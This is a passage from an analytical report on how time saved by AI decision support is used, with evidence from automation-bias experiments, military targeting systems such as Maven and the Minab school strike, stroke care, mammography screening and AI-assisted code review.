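Continuous warnings seemed most useful when a passenger had a heart attack over the sea. Pilots given both warnings and recommendations chose an airport 82 seconds sooner than those given only recommendations, though the statistical evidence for this difference is weak. Many had already picked Casablanca in case of an emergency, and the recommendation confirmed their choice. They had started generating options before the decision window opened, so this early thinking used none of the time they had for the emergency. After an engine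 failure, pilots spent several minutes dealing with the engine, and by then the aircraft had moved too far for them to simply use their earlier plans.

Seventeen pilots found the recommendations helpful or wanted them added, while eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. Two worried that double-checking the advice could slow pilots down. All the pilots accepted the warnings, but these could mislead too. The software marked slightly wet runways in red, and some pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they considered the runways safe.

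### Arguing with the software

A more demanding remedy is to have people defend their view against the AI's. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, asked 153 people with experience of applying to American graduate schools to predict whether applicants would get in. One group worked alone. Another gave a first answer, then saw the AI's prediction and the reasons for it. A third rated how much each part of the application should count, compared those ratings with the AI's and discussed the differences with a chatbot. The chatbot used GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old. The researchers chose four difficult cases, on which the AI was right only half the time.

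The median time per decision was 23 seconds for people working alone, 33 with the AI's prediction and reasons, and 236 with the discussion. Accuracy was about 60 per cent with the discussion and 52 per cent with the prediction and reasons. That difference was significant, but neither group's accuracy differed significantly from that of people working alone. People in the discussion group accepted 47 per cent of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw only the prediction and reasons, and they weren't significantly more likely to reject correct ones.

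The discussion took about 200 seconds longer per decision than reading the AI's reasons and prevented about seven errors in every 100 decisions, which is roughly 46 extra minutes for each error prevented. An organisation sorting routine applications would probably find this too slow, but at the levee, where an error was as bad as 1,000 minutes of delay, the discussion would be well worth the time if people could finish it before they had to decide.

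Both groups with AI had given their own view before they saw the AI's, so answering first wasn't enough to stop people from accepting most of its wrong predictions. The discussion made people examine the AI's reasons. Fifteen of the 48 people who had the discussion noticed bias in the AI's views, such as marking applicants down for coming from Asia.

The chatbot moved its ratings towards a participant's when it scored the participant's argument as strong, and eleven people thought it conceded too much. Software that concedes too easily does little to challenge someone who has made a mistake.

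Forty-three of the 48 participants said the discussion helped them make better-informed decisions. But this group trusted the AI less than people who saw only its reasons, and was less satisfied than people who worked alone. Lower trust was sensible because the AI was right half the time. People who saw only the AI's reasons were more confident than people who worked alone, but no more accurate. A manager who chose between these designs by users' reported confidence or satisfaction could easily pick the worse one.

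Research with newer language models also suggests that the best moment to show people advice depends on how much time they have. Fu's *presenting at CHI*, written for the University of Chicago, introduces a 2026 experiment by Jiayin Zhi, a doctoral student there. In it, 393 people had to make a reasoned decision about a realistic problem from a set of documents. They could use a language model only at the beginning, throughout, only near the end, or not at all, and had either enough time or too little. Having the model from the beginning improved their performance when time was short but worsened it when they had enough. If AI frees up time elsewhere in a decision, people may therefore do better to spend some of it reading the evidence before they consult a model.

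### When the AI is rarely wrong

The AI advice in most of these experiments was wrong, or at least not the best available, between a quarter and half of the time. An AI that an organisation trusts with important decisions should make far fewer mistakes, so people would get less practice at catching them. Rastogi's participants saw eight reversed predictions in 36 cases. If the AI were wrong once in 100 cases, a person would have to judge 800 cases to see eight errors, which would take more than five hours at 25 seconds each. Experiments lasting less than an hour can't show whether people still check carefully after hundreds of correct answers.

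Most participants were also lay people earning a few dollars, and their mistakes harmed nobody. The doctors and pilots had relevant training, but they knew the patients and emergencies weren't real. Someone about to take an irreversible step might check more carefully because a mistake would do serious harm, or rely more on the AI because of stress. These experiments can't show which is more likely. They also gave participants little else to do with any time they saved, whereas a person reviewing targets in a war may have another to review right away.

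## When saved time becomes more targets

A wartime targeting officer who saves ten minutes on one case can usually use them to start the next. That may be the right choice if the enemy sets the deadline, for instance by moving a missile launcher. But commanders can also create the time shortage themselves by asking for as many targets as software can propose. The people who check targets then have less time for each one, even though all the work before the check is faster.

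### From detection to strike

Armed forces call the steps from finding a target to hitting it the kill chain. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times, reports that these steps have traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. In the US forces, the Maven Smart System now does much of the work between the first intelligence and the final reviews.

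Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that the data company Palantir's Maven system classifies targets and recommends weapons. Maven also uses Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike. In earlier wars, planners often printed documents and waited hours or days for senior commanders to approve them, according to Singh's *How AI is reshaping modern warfare*.

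| Step | What people do | What AI has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Search images, video and signals for possible targets | Software scans the data and flags objects |
| Nomination | Check that a target serves the operation's aims and put it on a list | Much of this took minutes instead of hours before the Iran war |
| Weapon choice | Match each target with a weapon | Software recommends one |
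| Legal review | Judge whether the strike would be lawful | Software drafts a justification |
| Approval | Decide whether and when to strike | The file arrives sooner, but a person still decides |
| Strike | Launch the weapon | Little, once the crew has its orders |

The clearest time savings come before the legal review. A draft justification may spare a lawyer some writing, but the lawyer still has to check its facts. British forces also ask a policy adviser whether they should carry out a strike that the lawyer considers legal. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, points out that a lawful strike can still divide a coalition or lose the cooperation of local people. No fixed rule determines whether a lawful strike should go ahead, so the adviser has as much to think about in each case as before and has more cases to consider.

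### Gospel and Lavender

The best-known allegations of induced scarcity concern Israel's war in Gaza. Amoroso and colleagues draw on investigations that the magazines +972 and Local Call published in 2023 and 2024. According to those reports, an AI system called Gospel recommended buildings to bomb, and another called Lavender marked people as suspected militants.

Automation reportedly raised the number of new targets from 50 a year to 100 a day, about 730 times the old rate. Amoroso and colleagues attribute this figure to undisclosed sources in the targeting division, but Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, had publicly made the same comparison in 2023. The allegations about how people checked the targets are harder to confirm. One anonymous source compared the work to a factory and said superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. Another described spending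 about 20 seconds on a person Lavender had marked, just to make sure the target was male.

Lavender reportedly made errors in about 10 per cent of cases. Checking the target's sex could catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a man the software had wrongly identified as a militant. Amoroso and colleagues argue that a military that knows this and strikes anyway accepts that it is virtually certain to hit people it may not lawfully attack. Their argument depends on the reports being accurate.

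The Israeli military rejected the account of Lavender in a statement that the *Guardian* published in April 2024. It said that it uses no AI system to identify militants, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Logs of how long analysts spent on each target could help settle the dispute.

At 100 targets a day, one reviewer working an eight-hour shift would have almost five minutes for each, so the number of targets alone can't explain a 20-second check. If the sources are right about the 20 seconds, then Lavender's list was much longer, or superiors wanted answers faster than the workload required, or staff had stopped believing that a longer check was worthwhile.

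### What Maven sped up

In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written about Maven, says the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. She also describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the software had flagged each target. That is one man's experience, though it resembles the automation bias people show in experiments.

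The earlier comparison of 20 people doing targeting work in 2022 with 2,000 in 2003 adds to the concern. If the number of targets stayed the same, each would get 1 per cent of the working time it used to get. This does no harm if the other 1,980 people only did searching that software now does, but it matters a great deal if some of them were checking each other's work.

The Pentagon has presented the Iran war of 2026 as proof that Maven works. In *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May that Maven and a related data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets and had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also said that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East fell from weeks to hours. These two figures presumably cover different parts of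 the process, and neither measures how long a person spent checking a target.

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, according to Singh, more than 2,000 in the first four days. That works out to roughly 330 a day after the first day, far fewer than the 5,000 Maven could process. People can reject, postpone or never open a target that the software proposes. How carefully they make these choices depends on how many proposals they receive.

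### Twenty reviewers and 5,000 targets

No public source says how many people checked targets for the Iran campaign. As a hypothetical case, take a staff of 20 reviewers who each work one eight-hour shift a day. Together they have 576,000 seconds, so

seconds per target = 576,000 ÷ number of targets

| Targets a day | Targets per reviewer | Time for each | Time for each if breaks and meetings take a quarter of the shift |
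|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 96 minutes | 72 minutes |
| 1,000 | 50 | 576 seconds | 432 seconds |
| 5,000 | 250 | 115 seconds | 86 seconds |

If two people have to check every target separately, the time available for each check halves. At 5,000 targets a day, each reviewer would have less than a minute per target.

The number of missed errors can grow faster than the number of targets. Suppose 2 per cent of proposals are wrong, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors when they have 576 seconds per proposal but only half when they have 115. At 1,000 targets a day, they would miss 4 of 20 errors. At 5,000 a day, they would miss 50 of 100, more than twelve times as many. The catch rates are guesses. Experiments with AI advice give some reason to expect people to miss more errors when they have less time, but a commander can't use them to estimate how many more.

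The staff would need 100 reviewers to give each of the 5,000 targets the original 576 seconds. A force that uses AI to find five times as many targets should therefore expect to need more people to check them, even if it needs far fewer to search.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed officials directly involved in it, who spoke to Bloomberg for a story in the Los Angeles Times.

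The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2017, it was walled off from the base and had separate entrances, and a satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Guard facility. That entry went into Maven with other potential targets, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day.

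NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a *New York Times* report that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite images in which the school did not appear. This is hard to reconcile with the picture from 2018, unless the officials' images were older or people missed signs of the school in them.

If the officials are right, AI played a part in the process that led to the strike, but The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting doesn't show an AI system independently deciding to attack a school. The error was already in the database. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it's unclear why. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there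 is no evidence its software was at fault. Former military officials quoted by Military Times blame people, not AI, and point to the outdated data. Both human error in the database and overreliance on Maven could have contributed.

More time would not have helped reviewers who spent it rereading the same database entry. But Reuters found that the school had its own website and was active on social media, so someone who searched for current information about the location might well have discovered the school in less than the hypothetical staff's 576 seconds.

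Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, whose job was to look for civilians, by roughly 90 per cent. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. If that person had tried to check 1,000 targets in an eight-hour shift, they would have had about 29 seconds for each. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. Officials blame both the cuts and a decision to keep the team out of planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and it's uncertain whether one would have caught the mistake.

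In September, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike on Minab and another on the town of Lamerd were war crimes. The mission's report isn't binding.

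The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that top officials intend to hold back the Pentagon's report until after the elections at the earliest, although people familiar with it had called it all but complete for months. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force its release. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that three senior Democrats have also asked for inspectors general to examine AI's part in the strike. Their letter relies on press reports and adds no independent evidence.

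### Why the number of targets rises

Software that can process 5,000 targets a day doesn't oblige anyone to strike that many. At Minab, the pressure came from the administration, which demanded an overwhelming assault in the last days of February. Officials say this shortened the time for finalising targets. The administration might have ordered an equally large attack without Maven and brought in more staff to prepare it. But a government has less reason to give its staff a week to produce a target list if it knows they can do it in minutes.

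Officials also praise what they can count. Stanley's statement gives the number of targets struck, the growth in Maven's users and the time saved, but not the number of wrong targets that reviewers rejected. It also treats the system's effectiveness as settled. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026), an article by a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, warns that speed easily takes priority when every measure rewards momentum and none rewards deliberation. A reviewer who rejects a bad target lowers the daily total, and nobody sees the deaths this prevented.

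The risk of blame can push reviewers in the same direction. Amoroso and colleagues observe that people who override software may have to answer personally if they are wrong, while those who accept its advice can blame the machine. Talbert warns that people will approve targets by default if the screen requires five clicks to question a target and one to approve it.

Some targets, such as mobile launchers, disappear if nobody acts. A staff used to chasing them may wrongly treat a building as equally urgent. Language models may make this worse because they can find many more candidates than human analysts can, as the researcher Sophia Goodfriend notes in Singh's article. Reviewers then have to split their time among more candidates.

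### When speed saves lives

The military case for speed is strongest when targets can move. A missile launcher may fire and drive away before a long review ends. Singh quotes the missile expert Fabian Hoffmann as saying that AI image recognition may help American and Israeli forces find such launchers in drone footage. Talbert accepts that machines may need to act faster than people can in missile defence.

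Threats to a force's own troops are another good reason to hurry. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* quotes an Army report that calls Iran's attacks in the war's first hours the most intense sustained aerial attack on US forces since the Second World War. On 1 March, a drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. Commanders had reason to destroy missiles and drones in Iran as early as they could. But the drone that hit the post went undetected, and witnesses said the site lacked fortifications against such attacks. Better sensors and stronger fortifications might have protected those soldiers more than faster targeting.

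Neither reason applies in the same way to a building that has stood for years. The United States chose the day the war began, and it could have checked fixed targets well in advance. If the 20 hypothetical reviewers had spread 1,000 of them over thirty days, they would have had 4.8 hours for each instead of under ten minutes. Just before launch, they would have needed only to check a recent image. Striking many fixed targets at once for surprise doesn't require checking them all at the last minute. Planners do add some targets late, when new intelligence arrives or the aims of an operation change, and reviewers would still need time to check those on the day.

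The argument about tired analysts is partly convincing too. Stanley says that when the Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for tiny anomalies. Software that points them to the right moments can spare them much of this. But reviewing 250 possible targets in a shift is also exhausting, so AI relieves analysts only if someone limits how many they review.

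Speed also adds little if the software often misidentifies objects. Maven identifies objects correctly roughly 60 per cent of the time, according to Pentagon data cited by Military Times. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. Talbert describes reports of Chinese exercises in which decoys drew strikes away from real equipment, though he cautions that details are limited. An army that quickly hits decoys can report more strikes while running out of missiles.

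### Protecting time for checks

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses doubted whether human approval is enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, including speakers from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, but nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir. Admiral Cooper, who heads Central Command, says that people keep the final authority over what to strike and when, which could be true even if they had only 20 seconds to decide.

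A limit on targets per reviewer would protect some of that time. If every target needs at least ten minutes, 20 reviewers working eight hours a day can handle at most 960. Reviewing 5,000 a day would require 105 reviewers, so a commander who wants more strikes would have to find more reviewers first.

Commanders could set a different minimum time for each type of target, because a single minimum would be too long for a launcher about to fire and too short for a building near a school. The figures in this example are invented.

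| Type of target | Targets | Minimum check | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile launcher in open country | 100 | 2 minutes | 3 |
| Isolated military site | 600 | 10 minutes | 100 |
| Site close to civilians | 300 | 45 minutes | 225 |

These 1,000 targets need about 328 hours of checking, and the 20 reviewers can do 160 hours a day. If they check the launchers and isolated sites first, they can also check 75 of the sites close to civilians on the first day. The other 225 would take just over another day. The rule would therefore delay less than a quarter of the strikes, all of them in places where a mistake could kill many civilians.

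A minimum time helps only if reviewers use it to look for new evidence. Talbert suggests that before authorising a strike, the decision-maker should state in one sentence why the target meets the criteria now. At 5,000 targets a day and 15 seconds each, this would take 13 per cent of the staff's time. But at Minab, "the database lists it as a Revolutionary Guard facility" would have met this requirement. It would have been safer to require the date of the latest image and the name of whoever had checked it for signs of civilians. Talbert also wants different people to find and approve targets, and the software to hide its confidence level until the analyst has recorded a first judgement. He concedes that these steps need staff and time, and that people under pressure may treat them as a formality.

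AI could also do some of the checking. After Minab, Palantir added a tool to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. If such a tool flagged a tenth of 5,000 targets, the 20 reviewers could spend about ten minutes on each flagged target and still have a minute for each of the others. Its value would depend on which sources it checked. It might have flagged the school if it had compared the entry with recent images or the analyst's note from 2019, but would probably have passed it if it had read only the main database.

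CSET, the Georgetown research centre that also published Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's brief, recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which staff may use decision-support systems. It also recommends that operators involved in lethal operations pass examinations, and that units record AI flaws and user mistakes. If those records included the time spent on each target, commanders could use them to set the minimum time per target instead of guessing.

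The House committee's defence bill for 2027 would also make the Pentagon extend its directive on autonomous weapons to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

Stewart and Hinds, at the Red Cross, make the strongest case for slowing down when they argue for slowness throughout the process. Software could help by holding back a target until someone has supplied a recent image, or by sending it back for review when signs of civilians appear. These checks would suit fixed targets much better than a launcher about to fire. They would also need support from senior commanders, because an officer who is judged by the number of strikes has a strong incentive to dismiss the software's warnings without reading them.

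## Where saved time went in hospitals and software teams

Armed forces rarely publish how long anyone spent checking a target. Hospitals record when each patient arrived, had a scan and began treatment, and software companies' systems log when someone proposed, reviewed and accepted each change. These records make it easier to study what happens when AI speeds up one step. The most useful figure would be the reinvestment share, the fraction of the time saved by AI that goes to verification, challenge and deliberation. But most records don't show what people were doing between the recorded times.

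### Minutes saved in stroke care

In some strokes, a clot blocks one of the large arteries that supply the brain. Doctors can remove it by threading a catheter up from the groin, a procedure called thrombectomy. It works better the sooner they start, and every minute of waiting can do harm, so the main purpose of saving time is to treat patients earlier.

*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of AI software that detects clots blocking large brain arteries. All four hospitals in the trial, which were in the Houston area, got the software, but they started at different times (a stepped-wedge design). The order was random, except that the main teaching hospital went last because it needed longer to prepare. The software examined scans of the brain's arteries and sent an alert to the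 stroke team's phones, on average within five minutes of the scan. The team could view the images and message each other in the same app.

Among 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, the software cut the time from arrival to the start of the procedure by 11.2 minutes (95 per cent confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2). The median before had been 100 minutes. Faster detection may not explain the whole gain. The messaging may have helped teams prepare at the same time instead of one after another, and staff may have hurried because colleagues could see the case's progress.

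It's unclear how much patients benefited. After 90 days, 42 per cent of those treated with the software in use could live independently, up from 32 per cent before. But after adjustment, the odds of independence could have been anywhere from 0.42 to 4 times what they were before. Deaths fell from 31 to 13 per cent, a drop that is hard to attribute to saving eleven minutes. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues had no clear explanation, though they note that slightly fewer patients in the later group had a blocked carotid artery or a serious bleed.

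Two larger or newer non-randomised studies compared patients before and after hospitals introduced AI: *CATalyze-AI* (Olive-Gadea, Rizzo and colleagues, 2026) and *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* (Karlsson, Cadeborn and colleagues, 2026).

| Study | Patients | Change in time | Recovery after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues, Houston | 243 | Arrival to thrombectomy 11 minutes shorter | No clear difference |
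| Olive-Gadea and colleagues, Catalonia | 265 | Arrival to transfer request unchanged; arrival to thrombectomy 31 minutes shorter | No difference found |
| Karlsson and colleagues, western Sweden | 970 | Scan to thrombectomy 12 minutes shorter | No clear difference |

In Catalonia, neurologists assessed patients at two local hospitals by video and decided whether to send them to a larger hospital for thrombectomy. An AI tool could estimate the chance of a large clot from a plain scan, so the neurologists could request a transfer without waiting for a separate scan of the arteries. But the request still came about an hour after arrival, and the local hospitals scanned the arteries of 81 per cent of patients instead of 28 per cent.

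The extra checks at the start apparently didn't delay treatment. The larger hospital repeated imaging for 42 per cent of patients, down from 79 per cent, which may help explain why thrombectomy began 31 minutes sooner. However, only 111 patients had the procedure, and other changes between the two periods may have contributed. The second scan was also useful because only about two-thirds of the transferred patients whom the AI marked as high-risk from the plain scan went on to have a thrombectomy.

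In Sweden, AI made maps of blood flow in the brain available in six minutes instead of seven. Yet the time from scan to thrombectomy fell from 47 minutes to 35, so most of the gain must have come from something other than faster maps. Patients who first went to smaller hospitals gained the most. The on-call neurologist could now see their scans on a phone immediately, which may have sped up the decision to transfer them.

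The Swedish study was the largest, but it could still have missed a modest benefit to patients. About 46 per cent of patients recovered well. With groups of this size, the researchers would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement only if that share had risen by roughly 11 percentage points between the first year and the last. They would probably have missed a rise of two or three points, which would still be worthwhile for patients.

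The three studies measured the time between events, not how long doctors spent examining images or discussing a case. The Houston trial also included only patients who had a thrombectomy, so it can't show how much time staff spent on false alerts.

### Fewer readings in breast screening

Many breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram independently. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software sent low- and intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two. The software also gave the radiologists advice as they read.

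*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90 per cent of scans in the AI group went to a single reader and that the reading workload fell by 44.3 per cent. These figures are consistent if workload means the number of readings. Double reading 100 scans takes 200 readings. If 90 scans get one reader and 10 get two, the total is 110, which is 45 per cent fewer.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the trial's interim results for its first 80,033 women. Radiologists with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under standard reading, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. The false-positive rate was 1.5 per cent in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports a later analysis, in which the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without it.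 Most of the extra cancers were small, invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests that finding them was useful.

The trial also counted interval cancers, which are found between one screening and the next, because a detection rate doesn't show how many cancers the readers missed. The AI group had 12 per cent fewer interval cancers. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was no worse on this measure, and the difference wasn't large enough to establish that it was better.

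This result matters because if the software gave a low score to a scan that showed cancer, the scan would lose its second reader, and the remaining radiologist might also get misleading advice. If this had happened often enough to outweigh the cancers AI helped to find, interval cancers should have increased.

MASAI removed checks from low-risk scans, which saved 90 readings per 100 women, but it didn't use any of that saving to add a third reading for high-risk scans. Two radiologists read each high-risk scan, as they would have under the old system, but with the AI's advice. Another study, ScreenTrustCAD, used AI to add a check instead. Two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and a high AI score could send the scan to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. This detects more human errors but doesn't reduce the number of readings.

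The MASAI figures count readings and cancers, so they don't show what radiologists did with the time saved. Total reading time probably fell along with the number of readings. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations on AI in breast imaging, cites an experiment in which radiologists took just under two and a half minutes per case both with and without AI. But programmes may need the saved time to screen more women. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, notes that programmes are short of radiologists while guidelines now recommend screening for more age groups.

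### Twice as many code changes

Software developers usually have colleagues review a change to a program before merging it into the main code. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged changes per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records of 196,212 changes to follow 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

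The average active developer proposed 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. These averages cover the 564 developers active for at least three months. He et al. compared developers with their colleagues in the same month and attributed only part of the increase to AI adoption and use, a rise to about 1.46 times the earlier level. Developers worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

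The number of changes at the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The share of changes with any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Roughly, for every 100 changes before, there were 310 afterwards. The number reviewed therefore rose from 89 to about 211 and the number with a reviewer's comment from 39 to about 65, while the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99.

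| Type of human review | Earlier | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| All changes | 100 | 310 |

Human reviewers commented on more changes in total, but each commented on about as many as before. The number of changes that no colleague reviewed grew ninefold. Software reviewed 84 per cent of changes by the end, up from 19 per cent, so it probably checked many of these. A reviewer who approved a change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing wrong. Still, the figures fit Woods's law of stretched systems, because developers used AI to produce more and careful review didn't keep pace.

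Code changes written with AI took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to a final decision than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. That period includes time waiting in a queue, so reviewers didn't necessarily spend 20 per cent longer reading them. The AI-assisted changes also received about 9 per cent more comments but no more rounds of revision, which He and colleagues interpret as a sign that reviewers engaged more.

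Changes that received careful review also took longer. The slowest tenth of changes with human comments took at least 63 hours from start to finish before AI use rose sharply, 114 hours at the peak and about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered mainly because more changes skipped this kind of review.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that open-source developers, by contrast, merged changes written by AI agents faster on average than those written by people, possibly because the agents had narrower tasks. *On Autopilot?* (2026), which also studied open-source projects, found that 79 per cent of merged changes made by people working with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. A quick merge can therefore mean that a change was simple or that nobody else looked at it.

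Reviewers may also be paying less attention to code written without AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds that human comments per thousand lines fell for all types of change. But if AI makes code longer, this rate can fall even when reviewers spend as much time on each change as before.

### What flat revert rates can show

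The extra changes at He's company didn't cause an obvious rise in failures. The share of changes that undid earlier ones stayed flat or fell slightly. The merge rate drifted down from 91 to 85 per cent, which He and colleagues call essentially flat, but it is a weak measure of quality because lenient reviewers can accept bad changes as readily as good ones.

If AI had suddenly added many faults that colleagues noticed quickly, the revert rate should have risen. In the week after a merge, developers whose changes were AI-written were 5.3 percentage points more likely to propose a bug fix in the same codebase, but also 4.8 points more likely to propose a new feature. They seem to have been busier in general rather than fixing unusually many mistakes.

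People who have to deal with failures care about the total as well as the rate, and the total can grow even when the rate stays flat. If developers revert 1 per cent of changes, tripling the changes also triples the reverts. At the company, reverts per developer grew to about 1.4 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all changes.

Counting reverts also misses faults that nobody has found, faults that developers repair without undoing the change, and code that becomes harder to maintain over several years. A revert cannot undo a data leak, and developers may have used AI mainly for safer changes. The company's experience is therefore evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it is not evidence that the company could do without the lost human reviews.

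### What workers say they did with the time

Researchers can ask workers directly about saved time, which most system logs don't record. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024 for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). The survey covered 11 occupations, including teaching, accounting and software development. Workers who used AI chatbots reported saving an average of 2.8 per cent of their working hours, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week.

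Of these users, 80 per cent said they moved the saved time to other tasks, 25 per cent said they spent it on the task where they had saved it, and fewer than 10 per cent said they took more breaks or leisure. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent, so people could evidently give more than one answer. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), a revised analysis of the survey, puts the first two shares at 85 and about 30 per cent.

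These answers don't give the reinvestment share. "Other tasks" could mean checking a colleague's work or answering more emails, and people who spent longer on the same task may have improved the result or just produced more. The 2026 paper comes closer by classifying the new tasks that workers said AI had created. Reviewing the quality of AI output and dealing with ethics or compliance made up 35 per cent of them. But this is a share of tasks, not hours. It also includes teachers checking whether pupils wrote their homework with AI, so some of the checking was new work rather than a use of saved time.

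People also struggle to judge how much time they saved, because they have to guess how long the work would have taken without AI. Humlum and Vestergaard cite research suggesting that users of Microsoft's Copilot overstate their savings. Official records support the survey on one point. Using chatbots didn't change recorded working hours by more than 2 per cent on average, so there is no sign that many workers used the time to go home early. The survey also took place before AI agents wrote most of the code at companies like the one He and colleagues studied.

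### Applying this to irreversible decisions

The stroke studies are the most useful to people planning for a single urgent decision. They suggest that much of the delay comes from coordinating people, and that an early check can save time later. Both points could apply to a nuclear warning. But the case for acting as soon as possible applies only where delay itself does harm, as it does in a stroke.

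MASAI's approach is harder to transfer. The researchers could check whether removing a second reader was safe because they had tens of thousands of scans and could count the cancers that appeared later. A staff that makes 30 irreversible decisions without a known error can't rule out an error rate of nearly 10 per cent. If the staff uses AI to decide which cases need less checking, it may have no reliable way to tell whether the AI is choosing badly.

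The software company's problem could easily recur wherever people have an output target and a steady stream of decisions, as in wartime targeting. It doesn't depend on whether they can undo those decisions, though reviewers might resist the pressure more when lives are at stake. A president facing a single alarm has no queue of cases, so this finding is little evidence about nuclear launch. The reassuring revert figures don't apply to either situation, because nobody can undo a strike.

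## Why rivals may both decide sooner

Even when AI saves them time, two rival armies may both decide sooner, because each has to consider how soon the other might act. Suppose AI saves each army ten minutes, and both would like to spend that time checking. If one fears an attack within five minutes, it may skip its checks, and its haste gives the other a reason to hurry too. Because both sides create this time pressure, it is hard for either to end it alone, whereas a software company that wants more careful reviews can change its own targets.

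### How fear compounds

In a classic account of this problem from nuclear strategy, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Schelling (1958) examined the idea that a small initial chance of attack grows through a "multiplier" effect, because each side fears that the other will attack out of fear.

A simple formula shows how this could work. Let s be the chance that a side would attack for reasons of its own, and suppose that each percentage point of fear about the other side adds k points to that chance. If both sides are alike, then

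chance of attack = s/(1 − k)

If s is 2 per cent and k is 0.5, one side's 2 per cent adds 1 percentage point to the other's chance, which adds half a point in return, and so on until both chances reach 4 per cent. If k is 0.9, both reach 20 per cent. Weapons that strike faster are likely to raise k, because a side that waits too long has less time to recover.

Schelling also asked whether two rational players who understand their predicament could still fall victim to it. Two simple games suggest that they could.

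### A race that uses up the saved minutes

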